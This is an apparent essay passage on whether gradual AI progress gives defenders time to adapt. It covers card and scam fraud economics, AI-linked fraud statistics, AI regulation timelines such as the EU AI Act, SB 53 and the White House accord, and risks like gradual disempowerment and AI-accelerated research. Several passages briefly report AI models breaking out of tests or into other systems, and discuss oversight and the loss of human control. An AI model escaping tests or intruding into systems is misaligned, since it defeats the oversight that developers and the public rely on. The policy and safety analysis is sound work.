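Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore argued in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006) that security often fails because the people who could protect a system are not the ones who suffer when it fails. Suppose a fraud check costs a bank £2 million a year and prevents £5 million of fraud. If the bank bears all the losses, the check saves it £3 million a year after costs. If customers and shops bear four fifths of the losses, the check saves the bank only £1 million, which is less than it costs. The bank then has no financial reason to install the check, even though it would save customers and shops £4 million.

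Anderson and Moore's example was fraud at cash machines. American banks had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could show that the customer was cheating, while British banks could usually reject the complaint. Yet British banks spent more on security and still had more fraud, perhaps because their staff knew that nobody would take complaints seriously and grew careless. A comparison of two countries can't rule out other causes for the difference in fraud.

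Light Blue Touchpaper used the same idea to explain why British banks spent £1 billion to £2 billion on chip and PIN but less on online fraud. Losses from in-person fraud fell mainly on a few large banks, which could agree on a remedy, while online losses were spread over many shops.

Data on American debit cards allow a longer test. The Federal Reserve's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)* reports total fraud and each party's share of the losses, which is enough to calculate what each party lost per $100 of spending.

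| Who bore the loss | 2011 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks that issued the cards | 4.7 cents | 5.0 cents |
| Shops and other merchants | 3.0 cents | 8.8 cents |
| Cardholders | 0.1 cents | 3.8 cents |
| Total | 7.8 cents | 17.6 cents |

Fraud more than doubled as a share of spending, but the issuing banks' losses hardly changed. These banks decide much of how a card works. A shop can buy a chip reader but can't add a PIN to a customer's card, and a cardholder can do even less. The figures fit Anderson and Moore's argument, but online shopping also grew to almost half of debit spending by 2023, and because online payments have higher fraud rates, that growth alone would have raised the overall rate. Hayashi could not explain why cardholders' losses had risen, since neither federal nor network consumer protection rules had changed.

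Fraud can also appear to fall when banks shift losses to customers. For years, British fraud figures left out cases in which the bank refused to refund the customer. When banks introduced passwords for online card payments, one bank's terms made customers "financially responsible for all uses" of its system. Some of the fall in recorded fraud after 2008 may therefore be due to customers bearing losses that the figures left out.

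The same is true of volunteer-maintained software and antibiotic resistance, where the maintainers and drug companies who can fix the problem are not the people who suffer from it.

### Why card-fraud detection adapts quickly

Banks can quickly improve their card checks, partly because they soon learn which payments were fraudulent. A cardholder who sees an unfamiliar purchase on a statement has a strong reason to report it, and American debit card rules encourage people to report it within 60 days. Each report gives the bank a labeled example of fraud, so within weeks it can retrain its software on the criminals' latest methods.

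The bank also runs the detection software on its own computers, so a rule change applies to every card at once, without millions of customers having to install anything, as they would with a software patch.

A bank can also act on suspicion alone. It can decline a purchase within seconds, which may annoy an honest customer, or cancel the card and send a new one. If a fraudulent payment gets through, a chargeback can often reverse it. The detection software doesn't have to be right every time, because most wrongly declined purchases and missed frauds are easy to correct.

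Based on UK Finance's figures, British card issuers stopped about 61% of attempted card fraud by value in 2016 and 69% in 2025. The amount criminals tried to steal rose by about 20% over those years, while actual losses fell slightly. The estimate of attempted fraud depends on banks correctly judging which blocked payments were fraudulent, but the figures are good evidence that defenders kept pace with a gradually growing threat.

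### When the customer is deceived

These advantages mostly disappear when a criminal persuades someone to send the money. In April 2025, two customers returned to a British bank branch to pay a roofing company another £15,000, having already paid £16,000 for gutter work. The roofers had followed them and were waiting outside in a van. A bank employee called the police, who arrested two men on suspicion of fraud. The customers had made the earlier payments by chip and PIN, which worked as intended by confirming that the right people were paying but could not detect whether anyone was deceiving them.

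When customers are tricked into making a payment themselves, the bank learns of the fraud late or never. The victim of an investment or romance scam may take years to realize they were deceived, so software trained on confirmed cases learns from old ones. The bank can still block the payment, but the customer may insist on going ahead. A bank transfer often arrives within seconds and is much harder to reverse than a card purchase, especially if criminals move the money through several accounts. The deception also usually takes place on a social network or over the phone, where the bank can't see or stop it.

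In Britain, these cases are called authorized push payment fraud, because the victim authorizes the transfer. Losses came to £576.4 million in 2025, 19% more than in 2024. Losses from unauthorized payments fell by 5% over the same period.

In October 2024, Britain began requiring banks and other payment companies to refund most fraud victims. City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* explains that the rule covers transfers between British accounts, up to £85,000, unless the customer was grossly negligent. The sender's bank and the recipient's bank share the cost, which gives the recipient's bank a direct reason to keep criminals out. That bank can check who opens an account and freeze money in it.

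An independent evaluation published by the Payment Systems Regulator on July 1, 2026, found that the regulator's policies on these scams reduced fraud and brought net benefits in their first year. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) puts the reduction at £73 million. UK Finance's total, however, rose by £92 million between 2024 and 2025.

These figures do not necessarily conflict. UK Finance counts payments that the rule doesn't cover, and it records a loss when the fraud is confirmed, so some of the scams in the 2025 total began before the rule did. Criminals may also have moved to payments outside the rule, which would be another case of displacement. The effect of refunds alone is hard to isolate because the rule applied to the whole country at once, leaving no comparable group of British banks without it, and because the regulator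 had begun publishing each firm's record on fraud a year earlier.

The rule also had less effect on who pays than its name suggests. In its first year, victims got back 88% of the losses it covered. But across all authorized fraud, they recovered 61% in 2025, about the same as the 62% in 2023, when refunds were still voluntary at many companies. The rule probably did more to change how banks divided the cost among themselves, so it is a fairly weak test of Anderson and Moore's argument.

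Losses by type of scam give a better idea of what banks can prevent. In some scams, the victim means to pay a real person or company, but a criminal supplies different account details. Banks can catch many of these by checking whether the name the customer typed matches the name on the account. Losses from these scams fell from about £160 million in 2024 to £139 million in 2025. In others, the victim pays the person they intended to, but for an investment or product that doesn't exist. The name matches, so the check doesn't help, and people who trust the seller tend to ignore warnings. Losses from this second type rose by 35%, to £437 million.

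Making banks pay therefore seems to help where they have a tool that works. But the change can't be credited to the new rule alone, because scams of the first kind were already declining before it began. Their share of losses from authorized fraud fell from over half in 2020 to just under a quarter in 2025.

Banks argue that technology companies should also pay, since 66% of cases, accounting for 32% of losses, start online. UK Finance represents banks, which would benefit from sharing the losses, but the argument is a sound application of Anderson and Moore's. A social network can remove a fraudulent advertisement before anyone sees it, but the British rule doesn't make it pay if it fails to do so. In one trial with a large platform, sharing the banks' information raised detection of fraudulent advertisements by 30%.

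Some economists would worry that refunds make customers careless, which is why the rule has an exception for gross negligence. The number of cases rose by 7% in 2025, but that figure doesn't show whether customers became more careless or criminals became more active.

### How much fraud involves AI

The US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) counted AI-related fraud separately for the first time in its report on 2025. Its Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*. These made up 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of the $20.9 billion in total losses. In investment scams, the largest category, $632 million of the $8.6 billion in losses was linked to AI, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

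Total losses rose by 26%, or about $4.3 billion, in a year. Even if all the AI-linked fraud were new that year, it would account for only about a fifth of the increase. The FBI warned that its count might be too low, and it probably is, because victims usually can't tell whether a person or a program wrote a message. But some victims may also blame AI when the criminal used none, so the count is better evidence of how often people notice AI than of how often criminals use it.

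Other official figures are even less help in separating AI's effect from the general growth in fraud. The US Federal Trade Commission counted $12.5 billion in consumer fraud losses for 2024, up 25% in a year, but it sorts them by type of scam and method of contact, not by whether AI was used. UK Finance's loss tables have no category for AI either. Europol, the European Union's police agency, warned in its 2025 assessment of organized crime that AI was making online fraud more effective, but did not estimate the resulting losses.

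Individual cases show that AI can help payment fraud succeed. In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain, asking for a secret transaction. The employee suspected a scam but was reassured by a video call with what looked and sounded like the officer and several colleagues. All of them were deepfakes, which Hong Kong police said the criminals had made from existing recordings. The employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million, about $25 million. The criminals did not need to break into Arup's computers. Calling the officer back on a known number would probably have exposed the fraud.

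British losses from scams that impersonate a company's boss were £5.6 million in 2025, the lowest since 2021. Losses would probably be rising if deepfakes had already made this kind of attack common. However, one case the size of Arup's would more than triple that total and could reverse the trend, and embarrassed companies may not report their losses. Still, the growth in British scams was in fake investments, products and relationships. AI may well have helped criminals run more of those, but it is impossible to tell from the published figures.

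Banks and governments also use AI to detect fraud. The US Treasury credited machine learning with helping it prevent or recover $1 billion in check fraud in the 2024 fiscal year, though it did not say how much its older methods would have caught. The Bank of England and the Bank for International Settlements ran a more controlled test, Project Hertha, and reported the results in 2025. It used simulated data to measure what AI could add by analyzing payments across a whole payment system instead of one bank at a time. Combined with the banks' own checks, the AI found 12% more accounts used by criminals than those checks found alone. For criminal behavior that was new to the software, the improvement was 26%. The simulated criminals could not try to avoid the system, as real ones would once they knew about it.

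## How long governments take to respond

Britain's refund rule for scam victims is the kind of response gradualists have in mind. The government saw losses growing and changed who paid for them. Altman argued that a gradual transition to AGI would leave time "to put regulation in place". To test this claim, the table below gives, for each measure, the month the danger became public, the months when officials proposed and adopted a rule, and the month its main duties take effect.

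| Measure | Danger public | Proposed | Adopted | Applies from | Months from danger to duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses such as hiring | October 2018 | April 2021 | June 2024 | December 2027 | 110 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | November 2022 | June 2023 | June 2024 | August 2025 | 32 |
| California, SB 53 | May 2023 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 31 |
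| New York, RAISE Act | May 2023 | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 43 |
| Illinois, SB 315 (audits) | May 2023 | 2025–26 session | July 2026 | 2028 | at least 55 |
| White House accord (voluntary) | August 2026 | – | September 2026 | December 2026 | about 5 |
| US cybersecurity directive BOD 26-04 | April 2026 | – | June 2026 | December 2026 | 8 |

The dates in the first column are judgment calls. In October 2018, Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental hiring program because it marked down women's applications. ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The date for the accord is when three AI companies had disclosed that their models had broken out of tests, and the date for the directive is when Claude Mythos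 Preview was announced.

The result depends on the starting date. California's law began to apply about seven months after May 2025, when Anthropic released a model under stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. But a government that waits for a developer to announce such a model loses most of the warning that gradual progress is supposed to provide. In AISI's hacking tests, open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, so even a seven-month response could use up the whole adaptation buffer.

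### Europe postpones its main duties

The EU AI Act is the broadest of these laws and the slowest to take effect. It classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including software that sorts job applications, and requires the makers of these systems to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. The act entered into force on August 1, 2024, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* notes, but companies had two more years before most of the high-risk duties applied.

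The European Commission then proposed postponing these duties in November 2025, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and the European Parliament and EU ministers adopted the postponement in June 2026. According to Leaseurope, which represents leasing companies, the duties will apply to stand-alone systems from December 2, 2027, and to AI built into products from August 2, 2028, instead of August 2, 2026. The change took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), six days before the old deadline.

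The official reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*. This is reasonable, since a company can't easily prove that its hiring software is accurate enough until someone decides how to measure accuracy. But it also means that much of the work remained after the EU adopted the law. The EU had decided what to do in 2024 and was still developing the means to do it two years later, which added to the defense lag.

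The postponement took eight months from proposal to law, while the original act took more than three years. Lawmakers can evidently work faster when a deadline is close, although it is also easier to postpone existing requirements than to design new ones.

### What the American states require

California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed a less strict one, SB 53, exactly a year later. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) summarizes the California and New York laws. In California, large developers of frontier models must publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. Registration has opened under New York's law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Fines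 can reach $1 million for a first violation.

Illinois's law also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, but the audits don't begin until 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

These laws mainly help governments and the public notice a danger. That could shorten the first stage of the defense lag, but it doesn't directly speed up later steps, such as installing a patch at a hospital. A developer could publish its framework, report every incident on time and still release a model that makes hacking easier.

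### The White House accord

The federal government chose to make an agreement with AI companies rather than pass a law. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

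*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor should check it again. An independent committee of the board should oversee all of this and make sure that problems get fixed. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

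The accord originally had no dates. The companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some on December 3, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The wording on boards is weaker, saying that the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by January 31, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

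If the companies meet these dates, they will have auditors 93 days after signing, more than a year before Illinois's audits begin. But Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and that a company faces no fine for breaking a voluntary promise. The accord also covers only the companies that signed it, and Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.3, did not.

### A directive in 64 days

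CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04 on June 10, 2026, 64 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) gives AI as one reason for the directive, since attackers' use of it may leave defenders less time between the release of a patch and an attack. Federal civilian agencies must now ask four questions about each flaw:

- Can anyone reach the affected machine from the internet?
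- Is the flaw in CISA's catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities?
- Could an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain partial or total control?

A CISA directive requires federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days and check whether someone has already used them to break in. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley Rein, says the three-day limit applies when the answers to all four questions about a flaw point to high risk. But CISA official Chris Butera told reporters that three high-risk answers were enough, according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*. Agencies have until December 7, 2026, to adopt the new deadlines.

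Butera said that only 1% of the agencies' flaws needed a fix within three days and that more than 60% could wait for the next system update. The directive is more realistic than it sounds because it lets agencies postpone most fixes, though CISA gave them no additional staff.

CISA could act quickly because Congress had already given it the power, so no new law was needed. Federal law authorizes the Secretary of Homeland Security to issue binding directives on the security of civilian agencies' computers. CISA could also build on a catalog it had kept since 2021, an earlier directive, and a program for scanning agencies' systems.

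But CISA was also giving orders to other parts of the same government, which is much easier than regulating private companies. CISA is slow when it regulates companies, too. In March 2022, Congress told it to write rules requiring power companies, hospitals and other critical organizations to report cyberattacks. CISA published a draft two years later and missed the October 2025 deadline for the final version. So BOD 26-04 was fast partly because CISA already had the authority to issue it, and partly because it applied only to federal agencies. Butera could only encourage everyone else to follow it.

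The government can extend that reach somewhat through its contracts. FedRAMP (2026), which approves cloud services for federal use, made matching rules mandatory for cloud providers by the same December date.

Thirteen days after the directive, *'Act now'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported a warning from the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies, which expected AI models specialized for cyberattacks within months and called for a response from the whole of society. The warning didn't oblige companies to do anything. The forecast was about right, since Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 only 52 days later.

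### Whether agencies obey

The new directive has no compliance record yet, but the earlier directive it builds on does. *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) reports on scans of more than a million organizations' internet-facing systems for security flaws listed in CISA's catalog. CISA's deadline for fixing each flaw was binding for federal agencies but only advisory for other organizations, so the others serve as a rough comparison group.

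Federal agencies fixed critical flaws with a one-week deadline on time in 53.6% of cases, compared with 34.2% for other organizations. Across all deadlines, the agencies' on-time rate was about 15 percentage points higher on average. A binding rule probably helped, though the agencies may also have had more security staff or help from CISA. Edwards could detect only about a fifth of the flaws in the catalog and could not observe machines hidden from the internet.

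The agencies missed almost half of these deadlines, despite having a legal duty and a full week to meet them. The earlier directive required them to report their progress but did not penalize lateness, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. Wiley Rein's lawyers called the new timelines "bordering on unrealistic". Butera was confident that agencies could meet them and gave this as the reason CISA had not chosen a 24-hour deadline.

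A short deadline can also start too late, because CISA lists a flaw only after attacks have begun. Hackers exploited a flaw in PeopleSoft, Oracle's personnel software, between May 27 and June 9, according to Cybersecurity Dive. CISA listed it on a Friday in June and gave agencies until Monday, too late for organizations that the hackers had already robbed. In October, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a similarly short deadline for the PHP2Shell flaws. The deadline fell eight days after the patch and 12 days after the first attempted attacks.

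The rule also has to reach whoever installs the patch. In September, hackers stole sensitive details about thousands of FBI employees. Winter and Satter (2026) reported in *Exclusive-Accenture contractor removed from FBI following damaging data breach, sources say* that the bureau said a contractor had failed to install a patch issued to secure the system. Their sources said the system was PeopleSoft, though it is not clear whether the missing patch was the one from June. BOD 26-04 does not bind contractors directly, so CISA told agencies to review their contracts.

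### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), the legal scholar Gary Marchant called the gap between new technology and the law the "pacing problem" and gave two causes for it. Lawmakers wrote many laws on the assumption that technology would stay roughly the same, and legislatures, regulators and courts have themselves become slower to adjust.

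The EU AI Act illustrates the first cause. The Commission's 2021 draft regulated AI by its intended use and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers had to add the current rules after ChatGPT appeared, while they were still negotiating the act.

California's law could run into a similar problem, because it defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. If training methods improve as fast as they did in the image-recognition data that Pilz and colleagues used, a developer could match such a model three years later with a sixteenth of the computation. The law requires a state department to recommend new definitions every year starting in 2027, but the legislature would still have to pass them.

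Faster legislation would not be enough, because an early rule may be a bad one. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma. While a technology is new, society can change it easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Leaded gasoline went on sale in the United States in 1923, and health experts warned about it within two years, but they could not show what low doses did to the public. When the evidence became strong, companies had already built refineries and engines around lead. The United States banned it in fuel for road vehicles in 1996.

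Incremental deployment can help regulators discover harms they would not have guessed, by letting them observe a weak system in real use. But every release also attracts customers and businesses that would object to losing it, which makes the technology harder to change. Gradualism works only if regulators act while the harm is clear and the technology is still easy to change.

Collingridge advised choosing technologies that people can easily correct after finding a mistake. A model that runs only on its developer's computers meets this standard fairly well, but an open-weight model doesn't.

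### Forecasts and shocks

Small steps could also delay rules because no single step seems alarming. Suppose that each new model is 50% more dangerous than the last, and that lawmakers act only when a model is at least twice as dangerous as the one before. They would never act, even though the fifth new model would be 7.6 times as dangerous as the original. If they compared each model with the original, they would act at the second new model. A fixed standard, such as whether a model can complete a particular attack, avoids this problem, but someone has to choose it in advance.

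Several of the 2026 measures followed a shock. The accord's language on models that break into other systems came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed such incidents. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reports that Europe's postponement law also bans "nudifier" apps, which make fake naked pictures of real people. Lawmakers added the ban to the Commission's November 2025 proposal after people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexualized images of women and children around the New Year.

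An older American case shows how much a shock can speed up legislation. A bill to strengthen the regulation of food and drugs had been stuck in Congress since 1933. In the autumn of 1937, a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. Congress passed the law in June 1938, within nine months of the deaths, and added a requirement that companies show a new drug is safe before selling it.

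The state AI laws are the best evidence that governments can act without waiting for an AI catastrophe. California, New York and Illinois all acted largely because of forecasts. However, California's governor rejected the stronger bill and accepted one that relied mostly on disclosure, so forecasts may have been enough to persuade lawmakers to adopt only a mild rule.

Seven measures from the United States and the European Union are too few to show whether a sudden jump in AI capability would have produced stricter rules sooner, or whether those rules would have been any good. The seven also leave out every bill that failed, and it is easy to overlook shocks that led to no law.

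## When gradual growth fails to protect

Whether defenders kept up in the software, disease and fraud cases depended mostly on four conditions. A remedy had to arrive within the adaptation buffer, and defenders had to find out quickly when something went wrong. It also helped if the people who could fix the problem bore the losses, and if a few organizations could act for everyone.

| Case | Lag against buffer | Feedback | Who bears the loss | Central control | Did defenders keep up? |
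|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry | 59 days, too short for many | Clear warning, little action | Computer owners and patients | No | No |
| Replacing SHA-1 on the web | 12 years, just enough | Public estimates of an attack's cost | Website users | Yes, browser makers | Yes |
| Open-source flaws found by Mythos Preview | At least 20 weeks, too short for most patches | More reports than maintainers could handle | Users, not maintainers | No | No, though few known attacks followed |
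| Seasonal flu | Six months to make a vaccine, usually enough | Testing all year | The public | Mostly, through the WHO | Mostly |
| Antibiotic resistance | Decades, with few new drugs | Clear but slow | Patients, not drug companies | No | No |
| MRSA in English hospitals | Known for 40 years | Compulsory reporting | Patients, with managers held to a target | Yes | Yes, after 2004 |
| Card fraud | Checks updated within weeks | Fast customer reports | Banks, shops and some customers | Yes, for each bank | Yes, in Britain |
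| Scams in which the victim pays | Often confirmed too late | Late or absent | Customers, and increasingly banks | Partial | Only for some scams |

In all eight cases, defenders kept up if they had central control and fell behind if they didn't, although eight cases are too few to show that central control matters most. A long warning was not enough by itself, since defenders fell behind on antibiotic resistance despite one of the longest warnings in the table. Defenders also didn't need to be the ones facing the loss. Browser makers would have borne little of the loss from forged certificates, but they could replace SHA-1 for almost everyone.

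In all eight cases, however, defenders could survive a failure and try again, they could eventually see the damage, and the attackers were people or microbes. Some of the dangers people expect from AI lack one or more of these features, and history offers much less guidance about those dangers.

### Harm too large for trial and error

Banks learned about card fraud by losing money to it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that trial and error cannot work for a disaster that ends humanity, because nobody would be left to learn from it. Trial and error is also unacceptable for disasters well short of extinction. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would leave plenty of survivors to improve their defenses, but only after 800 million people had died.

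A long run of small incidents can also be misleading. Suppose that one incident in a hundred does 1,000 times as much damage as each of the others. There is a 61% chance that the first 50 incidents will all be small, yet the rare large ones account for 91% of the expected damage. Defenders who had seen only small incidents and budgeted accordingly would probably spend about a tenth of what the danger justified.

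The alternative is to calculate the danger beforehand, as physicists did with nuclear weapons. Before the first atomic test in 1945, they correctly calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. In 1954, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT. It released 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not react. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord compared the two calculations and concluded that experts with this record were not reliable enough to trust with humanity's future.

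People can sometimes prepare for a disaster they have never experienced. In 2022, NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit, a method that might one day protect the Earth. But astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path decades ahead, and asteroids don't become more capable over time, as AI does. Nuclear power is a closer comparison. A 1975 study for American regulators estimated the chance of reactor accidents from the failure rates of individual parts and identified small leaks and operator mistakes as important dangers. The industry did not do enough about these dangers, and four years later a stuck valve and a series of operator mistakes caused a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island.

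AI developers attempt the same kind of forecast with uplift trials. These trials show that people can learn about risks without waiting for a disaster. They also weaken the case for incremental deployment as a way to learn about those risks, because a developer can run the trials without releasing the model.

### Harm without an alarm

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their societies in many small steps, without a sudden jump in capability or an AI system plotting to take over. This loss of control might never produce a recognizable incident.

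The argument is that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content, and that reason weakens if AI does the work. The closest existing example is a state that can fund itself from oil revenue instead of taxes, which tends to be less responsive to its citizens. Companies that insist on human decisions would lose business to companies that don't, so each decision to hand more work to AI could make sense to the person making it.

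The usual statistics might not show a problem. Workers have received about 60% of American output for over a century. Suppose this share fell by one percentage point a year for 20 years while output grew by 10% a year. Workers' share would drop to 40%, but their total pay would be about four and a half times what it was. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people get richer while losing influence over what the economy produces. In their more extreme version, AI businesses bid up the price of land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

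A remedy in one area could also damage another. For example, if a government taxed AI profits to pay everyone an income, citizens would depend on the government for their living, and it would no longer need revenue from them.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that this account leaves out conflict. In the account, every feedback loop makes the problem worse, and society drifts toward disaster without serious opposition. But people react to what they think is coming. If enough depositors expect a bank to fail, for example, they withdraw their money and cause the failure. Jedlička expects the approach of advanced AI to produce political movements and countermovements, which could slow its adoption, reverse it, or split the world into regions that adopt it at different speeds.

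He is probably right that people would notice. California, New York and Illinois passed AI laws largely because of forecasts. But Kulveit and colleagues also argue that strikes and protests would lose their force as AI replaced workers and police officers. Opposition would therefore have to come while governments and employers still needed people. This is untested, because no large economy has ever run without human labor.

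Better statistics might provide the missing warning. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major company decisions made mainly by AI, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. Someone would still have to set the limit in advance, as with any series of small steps.

### Stronger models that the public has not seen

Incremental deployment can teach society only about the models that developers deploy. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and that the manuscripts covered 372 families of related results. Mathematicians had no chance to adjust to a slightly weaker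 version first.

In December, Anthropic also disclosed stronger models that it had not released. A chart by Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, included three internal models from August, September and November. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press, the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model.

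Defenders can get less warning if a developer delays telling them about a dangerous skill. Suppose a developer's model learns such a skill in January, the developer releases the model in July, and an open-weight model matches it the following January. Defenders have 12 months to prepare if the developer tells them at once, but six if they find out at the release.

Outsiders have often tried to estimate hidden progress from computing power, since large data centers are hard to conceal, but there is reason to doubt this method. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and that outsiders generally overestimated the figure. Much of the recent progress had come from better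 algorithms, not only from more computing power.

California's SB 53 sets its threshold at the same 10^26 operations. McCandlish said a rule based only on that number could miss strong models and had already left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. Anthropic now recommends a threshold of 10^25.

In a discussion on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the first writer worried that international agreements based on monitoring large data centers might already be out of date. A reply pointed out that McCandlish's disclosure covered only "most" Claude models, so the largest ones, such as Mythos and Fable, may have used more compute. The disclosure therefore doesn't show that the best models take little compute to train, but it does suggest that outsiders' estimates had been poor.

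Developers can warn people about a model without releasing it. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview while withholding it from the public, and OpenAI's manuscripts were a public sign of what its model could do. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a similar record of his company's progress two weeks before Kaplan. Both records use pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Pachocki proposed that each developer stop at agreed levels of loss and other measures until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

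*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) noted that loss alone is not a safe limit, because it doesn't depend on the later training stage that teaches a model to write code or solve scientific problems. A model could become a much better hacker in that stage while its loss stayed the same. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed publishing other figures as well, including how much of the company's research AI performs and how well people oversee AI agents. All of these disclosures were voluntary, so a company with a more worrying result could have kept it private.

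### Several threats at once

In most of the earlier cases, defenders could concentrate on one main danger. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued that AI could soon produce a century of technological progress in a decade. Defenders might then face new weapons, new ways for a small group to seize power, and disputes over whether AI systems have rights, all at the same time.

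"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" presents a thought experiment in which the discoveries of the last century happen ten times as fast, while people still think and make decisions at their usual speed. The time between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first atomic bomb would shrink from about six and a half years to about eight months. President Kennedy's advisers, who spent 13 days on the Cuban missile crisis, would have had 31 hours.

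Even if AI progress doesn't speed up, defenders can fall behind when threats arrive together, because the same people have to prepare for all of them. Suppose one team needs six months to prepare for each of five threats. If the threats arrive a year apart, the team is ready for each one six months after it appears. If all five arrive at once, the team isn't ready for the last until 30 months later.

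COVID-19 gave a limited example of how an existing defense can weaken when a new threat diverts resources from it. Doctors knew how to treat tuberculosis, but clinics moved staff to pandemic work and patients stayed at home, so the number of people newly diagnosed fell from 7.1 million in 2019 to 5.8 million in 2020. The WHO estimated that tuberculosis deaths rose for the first time in more than a decade.

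The best reply to this concern is that some defenses work against many threats. Sequencing the genetic material in sewage can reveal a new virus as well as a familiar one, and an offline backup helps a hospital recover from almost any attack on its computers. Different agencies can also work in parallel. But they have to share legislators' time, and broad defenses don't help much with questions such as who should control a powerful AI system. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought society could leave some problems until better AI could help solve them. They thought it had to deal with others earlier, because somebody might seize power or set rules that were hard to undo before that AI arrived.

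### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI speeds up its own development, past rates of progress become a poor guide to how much time defenders will have. Suppose capability takes 12 months to double at first and each later doubling takes 20% less time. Initially, attackers would become twice as capable while a defense that takes a year to install was being put in place. After five doublings, a little over three years later, they would become more than 16 times as capable during an installation of the same length, even though no single step in capability would be larger than before.

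Evidence that this has begun comes mainly from Anthropic. The company said in August 2026 that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In a private version of the report, it put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Most of the METR staff on the project thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks.

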